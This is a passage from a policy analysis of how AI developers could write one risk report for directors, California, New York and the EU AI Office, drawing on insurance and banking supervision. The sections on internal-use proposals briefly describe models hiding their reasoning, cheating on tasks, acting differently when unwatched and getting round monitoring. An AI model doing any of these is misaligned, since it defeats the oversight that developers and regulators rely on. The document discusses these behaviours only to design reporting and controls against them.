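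The messages released in Australia are government records, so they are poor evidence of when OpenAI's directors learned of the incident. A board that relied on quarterly meetings could easily have been among the last to know. If it had met in early August, just before the security team recorded the incident, its next regular meeting would have been in early November, a month after Kwon's apology.

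## Could one internal report serve directors and all three regimes?

Unlike incidents, most routine reporting deadlines are known months ahead, so a company could write one internal account of a model's risks and use it for its directors, California, New York and the AI Office. Much of the material overlaps, especially between a good board report and the EU's Model Report. The difficulties are items that only some readers need and test results that go out of date between deadlines.

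### Twelve items compared

The table lists twelve items that a thorough risk report might contain. The two states share a column because their laws require nearly the same documents. No regime lists what directors must read, so the last column is based on the directors' job, which is to decide on a release and supervise the executives who carry it out.

| Item | California and New York | EU code | What directors need |
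|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Yes, in a public summary | Yes, in full, with samples | The main results and what they mean |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | No, only the procedure for reviewing assessments | Yes, in detail | The whole argument, in brief |
| Uncertainty | Not named | Yes, with assumptions and the safety margin | How likely the main conclusions are to be wrong |
| Internal use | Yes, in confidence | Yes, including use in building or testing other models | What the model can reach and who watches it |
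| Mitigations | Yes, mainly in the framework | Yes, all of them, with their limitations | Those on which the decision depends |
| Weight security | Yes, in the framework | Yes, every measure and the attackers it should stop | Whether the company meets its own goal |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, how far evaluators took part | Yes, with any available reports | Findings, especially where outsiders and staff disagree |
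| Departures from the framework | No | In a yearly assessment that the AI Office can request | Each departure, when it happens |
| Dissent among staff | No | No | Who disagreed, and why |
| Forecasts | No | Yes, of future capabilities and the next six months' plans | The same, with the business consequences |
| Resources | No | Yes, those the evaluators had | Also what they asked for and did not get |
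| Decision requested | No | Only a later account of how the company decided | The options, their costs and a recommendation |

The states' documents expressly cover five of the twelve items: capability results, internal use, mitigations, weight security and outside evaluation. The AI Office receives some information on ten of them, if a later account of the decision counts. A company would have most of the material for a board report if it started from its Model Report, but would have to add more than half if it started from its transparency report.

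Only directors need the request for a decision, because officials don't approve any of the options in it. In the uplift case, management might ask directors to choose between releasing the model to vetted customers and waiting two months for a larger study. Directors would need to know the drawbacks of each option and how soon they must choose.

Information about dissent is also only for directors. Samwald and colleagues list open challenge of risk decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but a Model Report does not have to record who disagreed with its conclusions. Directors have to judge management's advice, so it matters to them if two of the five biologists thought the model had crossed the threshold.

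Some material is useful only to regulators. A specialist at the AI Office can use the scoring rules, the system prompt and random samples of output to check an evaluation, but few directors could. A board paper about whether to release a model also doesn't need the list of supported languages from a transparency report or the ownership details that New York collects.

Every version of the report should state its uncertainty, and the EU code offers a way to do so. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. A company that tells the AI Office that serious harm is "unlikely" but would have a "high" impact could give its directors the same estimate. Directors would learn more from it than from a memo saying only that the evaluators "cannot rule out" meaningful help.

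A common report would also have to label each risk with the legal definitions it meets. The uplift result would be labeled both catastrophic and systemic and go to everyone. A finding of harmful manipulation would carry only the EU's "systemic" label and stay out of the states' documents. Without the labels, whoever prepares the filings would have to work out the scope of each law again every quarter.

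### Two proposals for reporting internal use

The rules give developers the least guidance on internal use, and two papers try to supply it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes one standard for internal-use reports under all three regimes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists the facts that developers should disclose about the models they use internally.

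Delaney and colleagues wrote their standard at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They compared the three regimes' clauses on internal use and collected the kinds of evidence that leading developers already publish, notably in Anthropic's Risk Reports. They added items where they saw gaps, mostly on threats from staff. They don't report testing the standard with a developer.

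The report they want is a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It has to deal with two threats. A model might take harmful action on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For each threat, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity:

| | The model acts on its own | An insider misuses the model |
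|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on AI research and hacking tests; whether the model can hide its reasoning | How much help it gives with weapons or hacking beyond what public models give; whether staff can get round its refusals |
| Motive | How it behaves when it seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour | Background checks; breaches of security rules by staff |
| Opportunity | Which systems it can change; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour | How many people have access, including to versions without safety filters |

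Of these arguments, Delaney and colleagues expect the claim that a model lacks the means to cause harm to stop holding first, because models keep improving. Claims about opportunity are strongest when the company regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. They think motive will matter most in the long run, since a capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. A board could use this to decide what to ask about first. For example, if last quarter's report relied on the model being weak at hacking, directors could start by asking whether it still is.

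Their safety case requires the developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This comparative standard could cause trouble with the EU's AI Office, which discourages arguments that rest on a competitor's unsafe release. A Model Report must also justify why the risks are acceptable, and showing that they are no greater than those of available systems does not establish this. A developer that used the standard for all three regimes would need to add a justification of why the risks are acceptable.

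The standard's timing requirements go well beyond those in the state laws. A developer first considers whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or comes from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If it is riskier and the existing safety case no longer holds, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. If only part of the case has failed, the update can be limited to that part. A quarterly report covers small changes that have added up.

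Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows why the 14 days matter. Anthropic used an early version internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Under the filing schedule that New York has since adopted, the first summary to cover the model would have been due on April 30, 23 days after the public announcement.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions, to explain any evidence it leaves out, and to put full test methods in a technical annex. They would send the part on insiders to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a description of the company's defences to get past them. They add that when a developer decides what to redact from public summaries, it should consider that a misbehaving model might read them.

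The standard is intended first for the evaluation and safety teams who would write the reports, and then for regulators and auditors. It does not mention boards, so it has no place for a decision, a budget or a named dissenter. The section on counterarguments comes closest, but the team that reached the conclusion also writes that section.

The standard doesn't cover accidental errors by models, or attacks by outside hackers unless an insider helps them. The paper proposing it acknowledges that it exceeds the legal minimum in several respects, that the EU rules only arguably cover internal use, and that reports are of little value if regulators can't assess them. A developer could adopt only a small part of the standard and still comply with the law in California and New York.

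Charnock and colleagues, of the research organisation MATS, presented their proposal at a workshop of a machine-learning conference in Seoul. They reviewed earlier work on internal deployment and automated AI research, compared it with what companies already publish in system cards, and chose 15 questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** for example, how internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking
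- **Usage:** for example, whether models work without human direction for minutes, hours or days
- **Safety mitigations:** for example, whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors
- **Governance:** for example, which uses the company prohibits and roughly how many employees have access

They considered other questions, such as how many internal deployments are running at once, but gave them lower priority. For companies that find 15 questions too many, they single out four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it applies, and what share of changes to its main training process a human expert reviews. That share would suit a board report particularly well, because a director with no technical training could follow it each quarter and ask why it had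 fallen.

The two proposals define internal use differently. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers use the same model. Delaney and colleagues include a public model only if the internal version has greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters. If a company uses its ordinary public model to write training data for the next one, the report would cover this under the first definition but might not under the second, even though a flaw in the data could carry over into every later model. A common report should probably use the wider definition, since it is easier to cut material from one filing than to find out later that something needed was never written.

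Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level report for the public, with redactions where necessary, and a detailed, confidential version for regulators and trusted outside evaluators. Companies would decide which facts belong in each version. They would report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The reports would be separate from system cards because much internal work is unrelated to a particular release.

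The paper mentions board members once, alongside safety staff, as insiders whom greater transparency can reassure that the company takes safety seriously. Reassurance is a modest aim for directors, who may need to hear that the company isn't taking safety seriously.

The paper acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify such reports without access to the models, and that a company might stop looking closely at its own practices if it had to disclose what it found. Competitors could also feel pushed to move much of their computing power to internal research if they learned that another company had done so. The paper expects most of the costs to come at the start but does not estimate them, and it does not assign the work to any department. It does recommend one form of reuse, in which a company prepares its public report by redacting the confidential summaries it already owes the states.

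### Three ways to build the report

The simplest design is to send the same document to the directors and all three regulators. Any public version would have to be separate, because the company must remove the pathogen's name from anything it puts on its website, while the AI Office must receive a copy without such redactions. The shared document would have to meet the AI Office's requirements and might run to several hundred pages, and directors would have to find the board's decision within it. Officials would also read management's options, their costs and the staff's objections, which could change what people are willing to write. The states would hold a great deal of material that their laws do not require.

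Alternatively, the company could write a shared core report with separate annexes for the board and the AI Office. The core would identify the model version, give the main results and their uncertainty, describe the mitigations and internal use, and explain why the company considers the risk acceptable. The board's annex would contain the decision requested, the dissent and the budget. The AI Office's annex would contain the samples, test methods, forecasts and technical description. The states' internal-use summary and the public transparency report would be shortened extracts from the core, and the public report would also be redacted.

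A shared core lets the company write its most important judgements once. If the core describes the uplift result as "a difference that could be due to chance, in a study too small to rule out meaningful help", the directors and the AI Office read the same sentence. But the annexes could still leave them with different impressions, for example if only the board annex called the result "a serious warning". Someone would have to compare all the annexes before they went out.

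The third possibility is to keep separate reports but base them all on one evidence register, a database with an entry for each finding. Each entry would record the test, the model version, the date, the result, the evaluators' confidence in it and the events that would invalidate it. Each writer could choose the length, emphasis and timing that suit the reader. This design suits quarterly filings best, because staff update the entries as they work.

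A register keeps facts consistent but does less to keep judgements consistent. Suppose the entry for the uplift study gives the two groups' scores and the statistical test. The person writing for the board reports that the company could not rule out meaningful help, while the person writing for the AI Office reports no statistically significant difference. Both statements are accurate, but the AI Office would worry much less than the board. The company could prevent this by putting an agreed conclusion in each entry and requiring every writer to use it, but doing this for all the main risks would mean writing most of a core report.

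The core report with annexes fits the twelve items best, because most of them have several readers and only a few have one. A register to support it would help keep the evidence current. The combination costs more to set up than either design alone, and a small developer with one model might reasonably do without the register.

### Versions, strict rules and cross-references

A core report that several people edit will soon exist in several versions. Each version needs a number, an identifier for the exact model it describes and a cut-off date for evidence, and every annex should cite the version it belongs to. The EU code already requires part of this. Signatories that update a framework or Model Report must add a version number, the date and a changelog explaining what they changed and why. The American laws require developers to justify material changes to the framework, but they don't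 require version numbers or changelogs for the other documents.

Suppose a board committee approves a release on the basis of version 1.0 of the report. Six days later, a tester finds a way past the filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Staff repair the filter and describe the episode in version 1.1, which goes to the AI Office. The regulator has then received an account that the committee did not approve. Directors don't need to see every correction, such as a fixed spelling mistake, so the company needs a rule for which ones they review. A sensible rule would send a new version back to them whenever it changes a conclusion, a risk estimate or a mitigation on which the decision depended.

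Companies that operate under several laws often follow the strictest requirement everywhere. Here, a company would write its framework in the detail that New York requires, collect evidence to the AI Office's standard, file internal-use summaries on New York's dates in both states and keep all records for ten years. This would also close some gaps. For example, if a second uplift study obliged the company to update its Model Report, the company would correct its public transparency report at the same time, although neither state requires it.

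Following the strictest rule works where the regimes require more or less of the same thing, but some of their rules conflict or use different tests. The strictest confidentiality rule would keep the details of a pathogen from as many people as possible, while under the strictest disclosure rule the AI Office receives them. No definition of risk is the strictest in every respect. California's and New York's laws apply above a fixed amount of training compute, even if the model is no more dangerous than those already on sale. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest at least a brief report on such a model, although their own test of relative risk would leave it out. A company has to apply both the compute test and the relative-risk test, and report if a model meets either.

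According to Samwald and colleagues, the EU code also lets a developer's Model Report refer to information already given to the AI Office in other reports or notifications. For instance, the developer could cite its framework for the definitions of its risk tiers, or an earlier incident report for the history of a security breach. It may also write one Model Report for several models if readers could not understand one model's assessment without the others.

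This permission covers only documents that the AI Office already has. A summary filed in California does not count, but the developer could send the AI Office a copy and then refer to it. SB 53's confidentiality clause, in AGORA's copy, restricts what the state office does with the summary and does not forbid the company from sharing its own text. The developer could not, however, refer New York to its Model Report instead of filing a summary there. The New York State Senate text requires the developer to transmit a summary to the state's office and has no clause on cross-references, and the office would not have the Model Report.

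Every cross-reference should specify which version of a document it cites. If a Model Report from March cites "our framework" and the company loosens the framework in May, a reader in June cannot tell which thresholds the company applied in March.

### A release on March 1, 2027

A hypothetical large developer has signed the EU code and plans to release its most capable model in the United States and the EU on Monday, March 1, 2027. Its own rules require a board committee to approve the release, though none of the three regimes requires this. It has told California that it will file internal-use summaries on the same dates as in New York. The calendar does not account for public holidays.

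| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday, January 11, 2027 | Staff start to use the model; the main evaluations begin |
| Friday, February 5 | Evaluations end after 20 business days; evidence cut-off for the core report |
| Monday, February 15 | Last day to approve the EU framework, if the company has none in place |
| Thursday, February 18 | The board committee reads the core report and its annex, and approves the release |
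| Monday, March 1 | Release. Transparency report due in both states; Model Report or interim report due in the EU |
| Monday, March 22 | Full Model Report due, if the company used the extension |
| Friday, April 30 | Internal-use summaries for January to March |
| Friday, July 30 | Internal-use summaries for April to June |
| Wednesday, September 1 | Six-month update of the Model Report |
| Saturday, October 30 | Internal-use summaries for July to September |
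| Wednesday, March 1, 2028 | Latest date for the yearly assessment of the EU framework |

The framework would be due earlier if the company had notified the Commission of the model before January 18, because the four-week limit after that notice would run out first. The last date would also be earlier if an older model had already started the 12-month period. Both states also require a yearly review of the framework, so the company could do all three reviews at once and give the board the result.

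Staff have only nine business days between the evidence cut-off and the committee's meeting to write the core report. If the evaluators asked for another week, the company would have to postpone the meeting, give staff less time to write or send directors a report with results missing. Postponing the meeting would be hard if marketing staff had already announced a release date.

An interim report would help with the EU deadline by letting the company hold back the evaluation results until March 22, but it should rarely be necessary. If directors saw those results on February 18, the company would need a good reason for not giving them to the AI Office 11 days later. Needing time to format several hundred pages of samples might be one. If directors had not seen the results either, it would be unclear what they based their approval on, which is a more serious problem.

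The legal deadlines for the internal-use summaries fall long after internal use begins. Staff start using the model on January 11, but the states learn of this on April 30, two months after customers get access. If the company followed Delaney and colleagues and counted the 14 days from first internal use, it would report by January 25, which is 95 days earlier. The main evaluations would still be running, so the January report would have to rely on early tests and limits on what the model could access. The company could give the committee the same text, and directors would then know about the model's internal use before management asked them to release it.

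### What the company can reuse, and when it goes stale

One set of evaluations can support the committee's decision, the transparency report and the Model Report, provided the company releases the model it tested. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch. If this company trained its model further after February 5, it would need to run at least a quick set of tests on the final version before presenting the old results as current.

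| Evidence | Where the company can reuse it | What makes it stale |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Board report, transparency report, Model Report; the part of an internal-use summary on insiders | Further training, new tools or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities |
| Tests of customer filters | Board report, transparency report, Model Report | A reliable way past the filters |
| Attacks on internal monitoring | Board report, internal-use summary, Model Report | New permissions for the model, or a breach |
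| Number of staff with access | Board report, internal-use summary | The end of each quarter |
| Record of misbehaviour in internal use | Board report, internal-use summary, updates to the Model Report | Any new episode |

Careless reuse would do the most harm in the April summary. Suppose a company copied the paragraph on its uplift study from its transparency report into that summary. If the evaluators tested the version that customers will get, which refuses many questions about pathogens, while some researchers at the company have a version without those refusals, the result could be sound for customers but would understate how much help a dishonest employee could get. The paragraph would also contain nothing on whether the model can get round the company's monitoring, a risk that the framework must cover under both state laws.

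By July 30, the uplift study is about six months old. Delaney and colleagues would let the company refer to it without rerunning it, as long as the result remains valid, because such studies take a long time and need repeating only after a significant gain in capability. A routine quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the earlier argument and update frequently changing figures, such as access counts, security incidents and usage. Directors would mainly need to read those new figures, and a comparison with the previous quarter would help them more than repeating the argument.

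If the company had connected the model in May to software for planning laboratory experiments, it could no longer safely rely on the January result. If it had offered the new tool to customers and the change materially undermined the company's justification, it would have had to finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before offering the tool. If only staff had the tool, the states might not hear about it until July 30.

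The September update must draw on a full assessment of the model's systemic risks, although the code (Samwald et al.) lets signatories keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Even if the model has changed little since March, earlier results can become outdated because evaluators may have found better ways to bring out its capabilities. Under the code, a material improvement in evaluation methods can itself be a reason to update a report.

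To run new evaluations for 20 business days, the company would have to start by about July 19 and finish on August 13, which leaves time for a committee meeting on August 19. Any new results relevant to internal use could also go into the October summaries. If the company planned its board meetings around the financial quarter instead, the committee might next meet in October, after the AI Office had received the update.

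The company can skip the September update if it will release a more capable model within a month. Customers could keep using the old model, and its Model Report would still contain the evidence from January. The next board report would probably be about the new model, so directors would receive an updated assessment of the old one only if they asked or the company's own rules required it.

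## What happens when regulators read the board's own risk report?

Insurers and banks have let their supervisors read internal risk assessments for years, so their experience gives some idea of how a shared core report might work at an AI developer. Financial regulators first required companies to assess their risks for their own directors, and then asked to see the result. The people who wrote the AI rules started from what officials and the public need, which is partly why the rules contain so little about boards.

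### Insurers' own risk assessments

Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances, requires every insurer to carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) at least once a year. The insurer identifies the risks in its business, including those it can't quantify, and works out how much capital it needs to survive them. It may choose its own methods. For example, a home insurer might estimate the cost of two severe storms in one year, then decide whether to hold more capital, buy insurance of its own or sell fewer policies on the coast.

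Staff do the analysis, but the board has to direct it. Under the guidelines in *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, directors approve the policy for the assessment, steer how staff carry it out and challenge the results. The insurer keeps four documents: the policy, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. The record must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment, and should show how the board challenged the results. A similar record of the uplift study would show which director asked about the size of the groups and what the evaluators answered.

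EIOPA lets an insurer send supervisors the same report it uses internally if the insurer thinks the report has enough detail for them. The insurer has two weeks from the end of the assessment to send it. The board should have approved the results by then, so directors normally see them before supervisors do.

In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA. The plan would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines, and the revised versions take effect on January 30, 2027, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association (Hadjistyllis, 2026). EIOPA considers some of the guidelines redundant because insurers already follow them. The actuaries reply that insurers may behave consistently because the guidelines exist. Insurers will still have to carry out an ORSA whatever the outcome,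 because the directive itself requires it.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, wrote the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) for states to adopt. The NAIC made adoption by 2018 a condition of a state's accreditation, according to *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a page from the insurers' trade group NAMIC. The act requires an insurer to carry out an ORSA every year, and again whenever its risks change significantly. The insurer must send the state commissioner a high-level summary on request, at most once a year.

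The chief risk officer, or another executive with the same job, must sign this summary. The signer attests, to the best of their knowledge, that the insurer uses the process the summary describes and that the board or a committee has received a copy. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a requirement. If they did, an AI developer's head of safety could not send California an internal-use summary without also giving it to the directors. A director could still leave the report unread, since the signer attests only that the board or a committee received it.

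The model act also lets insurers reuse documents. An insurer may file any combination of reports that together contain the required information. It may also file a recent report that it gave to another state or a foreign supervisor, if the information is comparable. New York gives AI developers no such option.

### The statement that bank directors sign

EU banks carry out a similar exercise, the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, says in its guide that it expects a bank's management body to approve the main elements of the process and receive its results at least quarterly (ECB, 2026). Once a year, the management body also signs a short capital adequacy statement giving its judgement on whether the bank has enough capital and the main reasons for that judgement. Signing the statement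 makes it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't properly reviewed figures prepared by others.

In a separate clarification, the ECB (2026) tells banks to send the internal documents they already use rather than prepare a special report. Banks send new or significantly revised documents during the year, and a set of key documents by March 15. The board does not have to approve existing documents again before the bank submits them, but its minutes should show that it approved them the first time.

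Banks include a "reader's manual" with the internal papers they send to supervisors, to make information easier to find. In it, the bank lists the documents, describes what has changed in each, and confirms that the set is complete. An index links every item the supervisor requires to a document and, where useful, a page. If an item is missing, the bank explains why it is not relevant. An AI developer could attach a similar index to its core report. An official at the AI Office would then know where to find the uplift transcripts and whether the company had left anything out.

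These expectations do not have the force of law. PwC Legal's *ECB SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* reports that the ECB has confirmed that its guides create no obligations beyond existing legislation, and that departing from a guide should not by itself cause supervisors to react.

An AI developer's directors could sign a comparable statement before a release, such as "We judge the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because of the filter on questions about pathogens." But a bank's directors compare an amount of capital with a known requirement, and a supervisor can check their arithmetic. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, so the AI statement would rest much more on judgement.

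### Did boards use the reports?

EIOPA (2017) reviewed what national supervisors had observed by the end of 2016, the first year of Solvency II. Most insurers had set up an adequate process for assessing their own risks, and the people in charge of key functions took part in it. However, directors seemed not to be fully involved and did not challenge crucial parts of the assessment. At most insurers, the board's strategic decisions did not reflect the results.

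Some of the reports were also weak. Solvency II has a standard formula for capital, based on a hypothetical average insurer. Each company is supposed to assess how far its own risks differ from that average, but some reports left out this assessment, and some companies relied on the formula automatically. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it assessed only the four risks that the EU code always requires and did not consider what was unusual about its own model.

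These findings describe the first year of a new system, and boards may have improved since then with the help of supervisors' feedback. By the end of 2016, 23 of 31 national supervisors had commented on individual insurers' assessments, and 20 had published general comments for the industry. But neither state's AI law requires officials to comment on an internal-use summary.

In its clarification, the ECB repeats an earlier review's finding of "clear deficiencies" in how banks justified what they counted as internal capital. It also asks banks for evidence that the ICAAP affects concrete decisions, such as pay, dividends and product pricing. The same test would suit an AI developer. If none of four quarterly risk reports had led its directors to delay a release, add a safeguard or give the evaluators more time, officials could reasonably question the reports' purpose.

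### Would people write less honestly?

The main objection to sharing a board report is that its authors would become more careful about what they write. An evaluator writing only for directors might say, "I think this model has crossed the threshold." If she expected an official to read the same page, she might write that the results were inconclusive and tell the committee's chair the rest by phone. Or she might keep the sentence, and her manager might send the draft to the company's lawyers, who would remove it. Sharing the report would then leave the other directors knowing less, without the official learning any more than before.

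Something like this happens after cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on such incidents. They found that companies often let lawyers direct the technical investigation to keep its findings confidential. The lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and sometimes not to write a report at all, which made the companies less able to learn from the attack. The lawyers mostly feared that customers would use the report in a lawsuit. If AI developers have the same fear, keeping filings out of private litigation would encourage candour more than keeping them from regulators.

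The Federal Reserve provides evidence on both sides. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings, with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced less disagreement once they knew outsiders would read their words. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) analysed the text of the transcripts and also found more conformity, especially among less experienced members. But they found that those members came better prepared, and they thought this benefit probably outweighed the harm. A confidential filing has far fewer readers than a published transcript, so both effects would presumably be weaker.

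The evidence from insurers and banks doesn't show whether risk reports become more defensive when supervisors read them, because supervisors' reviews don't compare the reports they read with reports they didn't. Supervisors do criticise thin analysis and passive boards in these reviews, but those problems could come from defensive writing or from inexperience.

Defenders of sharing often reply that regulators can demand internal records anyway, so an author gains little by softening the official version. This argument is good in insurance, where the NAIC model act lets commissioners ask for the documents behind a summary. It also works fairly well in the EU, where the AI Office can demand documents from developers. It is weaker in California and New York, where officials would probably need an investigation by the attorney general to get those records.

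Even regulators with strong powers to demand records can obtain only what somebody wrote down, so they may never learn of doubts that an evaluator raised only by phone. The company itself has to make sure such doubts are recorded, for example by having each evaluator, before any manager sees the draft, write down a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Directors have their own reason to insist on this, because a board that does not record its concerns may later find it hard to show that it had any. In the Blue Bell case, the lack of any discussion of listeria in the minutes helped the shareholders.

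### Legal privilege

Some of what directors read is legal advice, which attorney-client privilege may protect. The privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret, even from a court, if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981). If a developer asks its lawyer whether the uplift result triggers a duty under its framework, the lawyer's answer is privileged, but the test scores are not.

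Sending a draft through the legal department doesn't make it privileged either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over an outside firm's report on the theft of the bank's customers' data. Lawyers had commissioned the report, and the bank argued that it was preparation for litigation, which the law also protects. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. A board report on whether to release a model has an obvious business purpose, so a court could probably order the developer to hand over most of it too.

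A company can also lose the protection by sharing the advice. Suppose the core report quotes a lawyer's view that the company has probably broken its framework, and the company sends that page to California. A customer who later sues could argue that the company waived the privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. The company could reply that it waived the privilege only for the state, but most federal appeals courts have rejected such "selective waiver", including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in the 1970s, and drafters considered adopting it nationally in a 2008 federal rule on waiver but left it out.

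Congress solved this problem for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a person who gives information to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision keeps any privilege against everyone else. A bank can therefore show an examiner a memo from its lawyers and still withhold it from plaintiffs. The NAIC model act has a similar clause for insurers' assessments.

AI developers have no equivalent rule written for them. Neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act contains a clause on legal privilege. But New York may have created similar protection by accident. The federal rule covers information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor in any of its regulatory processes, and DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks, so a developer could argue that the rule protects what it files there. No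 court appears to have considered this argument, and Congress evidently had banks in mind, so a cautious company would not depend on it. The argument would fail in California because the Office of Emergency Services does not supervise banks.

Legal privilege is narrower in EU competition cases, where the Court of Justice has held that it covers only communications with independent lawyers. The Commission can therefore read a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If the Commission takes the same approach under the AI Act, privilege would not protect a memo from a developer's general counsel.

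The practical solution is to keep legal advice out of the core report. The report can state that the model may have crossed a threshold and describe what the company did about it. A separate memo, sent only to directors, can explain whether this breaks the law.

### What shareholders can obtain

Shareholders may also get to read the board's copy. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can inspect certain company records. Courts used to decide case by case which records a shareholder could inspect, and sometimes ordered companies to produce executives' emails.

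Amendments in March 2025 replaced this with a list that includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. To get other records, such as emails, a shareholder must now usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If a company has no minutes of board meetings, a court can order it to produce the closest substitute.

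The board report is therefore among the first things a shareholder would see. If a committee read it on February 18 and approved a release the same day, it is on the list of records that shareholders can inspect. A quarterly report that directors only discussed might not be, because they took no action on it. The amendments could tempt managers to leave their doubts out of the board report and put them in emails, which are now harder for shareholders to get.

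Companies keep some protection when a shareholder requests records. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the company can redact unrelated passages and require the shareholder to keep the rest confidential. Privileged advice normally stays secret, although Delaware courts can order a company to show it to shareholders for good cause. Filing the report with a regulator doesn't change these rules, because the shareholder is requesting the company's own copy.

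### Who else can read a filing?

Confidentiality rules for AI filings mostly deal with members of the public who request government records. The insurance model act covers several other kinds of outsiders.

| | California | New York | EU AI Office | US insurance model act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Internal-use summaries exempt | Exempt, apart from the apparent drafting error | Possible, with exceptions for security and commercial interests | Exempt |
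| Private lawsuits | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Nobody can obtain the regulator's copy or use it as evidence |
| Passing reports on | Clause covers incident reports and employees' reports only | To any government body, at the office's discretion | To foreign regulators only under confidentiality arrangements | Only to recipients who promise secrecy in writing |
| Privilege after filing | No clause | No clause | No clause | Survives |

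The NAIC wrote its act with input from insurers' trade groups. It believed the act should satisfy their worries about confidentiality, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012). California has a version of the act, and the legislature declares in the state's Insurance Code that an insurer's summary will contain trade secrets that could harm the company if made public. The legislature did not give that reason for keeping internal-use summaries secret under SB 53.

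The gap on lawsuits matters most for candour, given what Schwarcz and his colleagues found. A customer suing a developer could ask a court to order the state office to produce an internal-use summary. California officials could object under the state's general privilege for information they receive in confidence, but a judge would weigh the need for confidentiality against the customer's need for the summary. The insurance act also protects less than it appears to, because its ban covers the regulator's copy but does not mention the copy in the insurer's own files.

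New York's discretion to pass summaries on creates a different risk. Under the New York State Senate text, a report stays exempt from the state's public-records law after DIGIT sends it to another government body. But New York can't make a federal agency follow state law, so the agency would need a separate exemption to withhold the report. The act doesn't require the recipient to promise confidentiality. California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on an incident report, while New York officials can decide whether to consider those risks.

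Baker Tilly's *NAIC ORSA implementation subgroup adopts regulator best practices* reports that a state insurance regulator should encourage other states to use its analysis of an insurer's assessment instead of the full summary. If another state needs the summary, the sender should first check that the other state has adopted the model act's confidentiality provisions. DIGIT could limit what it shares in the same way. It might warn a disaster agency that a developer's internal model has become much better at attacking power grids, without passing on a description of the developer's network.

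In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Anyone in the EU can ask for the Commission's documents under a general 2001 law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. Legally, a Model Report is therefore a little more open to disclosure than a summary in California, although it contains far more information.

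### A restricted annex for weight security

None of these rules would stop hackers from stealing the report from a director's laptop or a government server. A document that explains where a developer stores its model weights, who holds the keys and which weaknesses remain would be valuable to anyone who wanted to steal the weights. Directors still need to know whether the security works, and the EU code requires developers to describe their security measures to the AI Office.

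The company can meet both needs by dividing the material between a core report and an annex. The core report would state the security goal, whether the company meets it, the result of the latest test and the deadline for fixing any serious weakness. For example, it might say, "In January, hired attackers reached a system one step away from the weights. Staff have closed two of the three weaknesses and will close the third by March 15." A director can ask why the third weakness is taking so long to fix without knowing what it is. The annex would hold the rest, such as network diagrams, descriptions of the weaknesses, the rules that trigger alarms and the names of staff with access.

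The company would keep the annex on one protected system, let people read it there but not copy it, and log each reader. The core report should mention the annex, as a bank's index would, and give its version number. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text. An investigator could then confirm a year later that the annex in the company's files is the one directors had available when they approved the release.

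The company cannot withhold security information that the EU code requires just because it is in a restricted annex. For the most sensitive details that the code does not require, the company could offer to let AI Office officials read the annex on its premises. Routine filings in California and New York do not require the annex.

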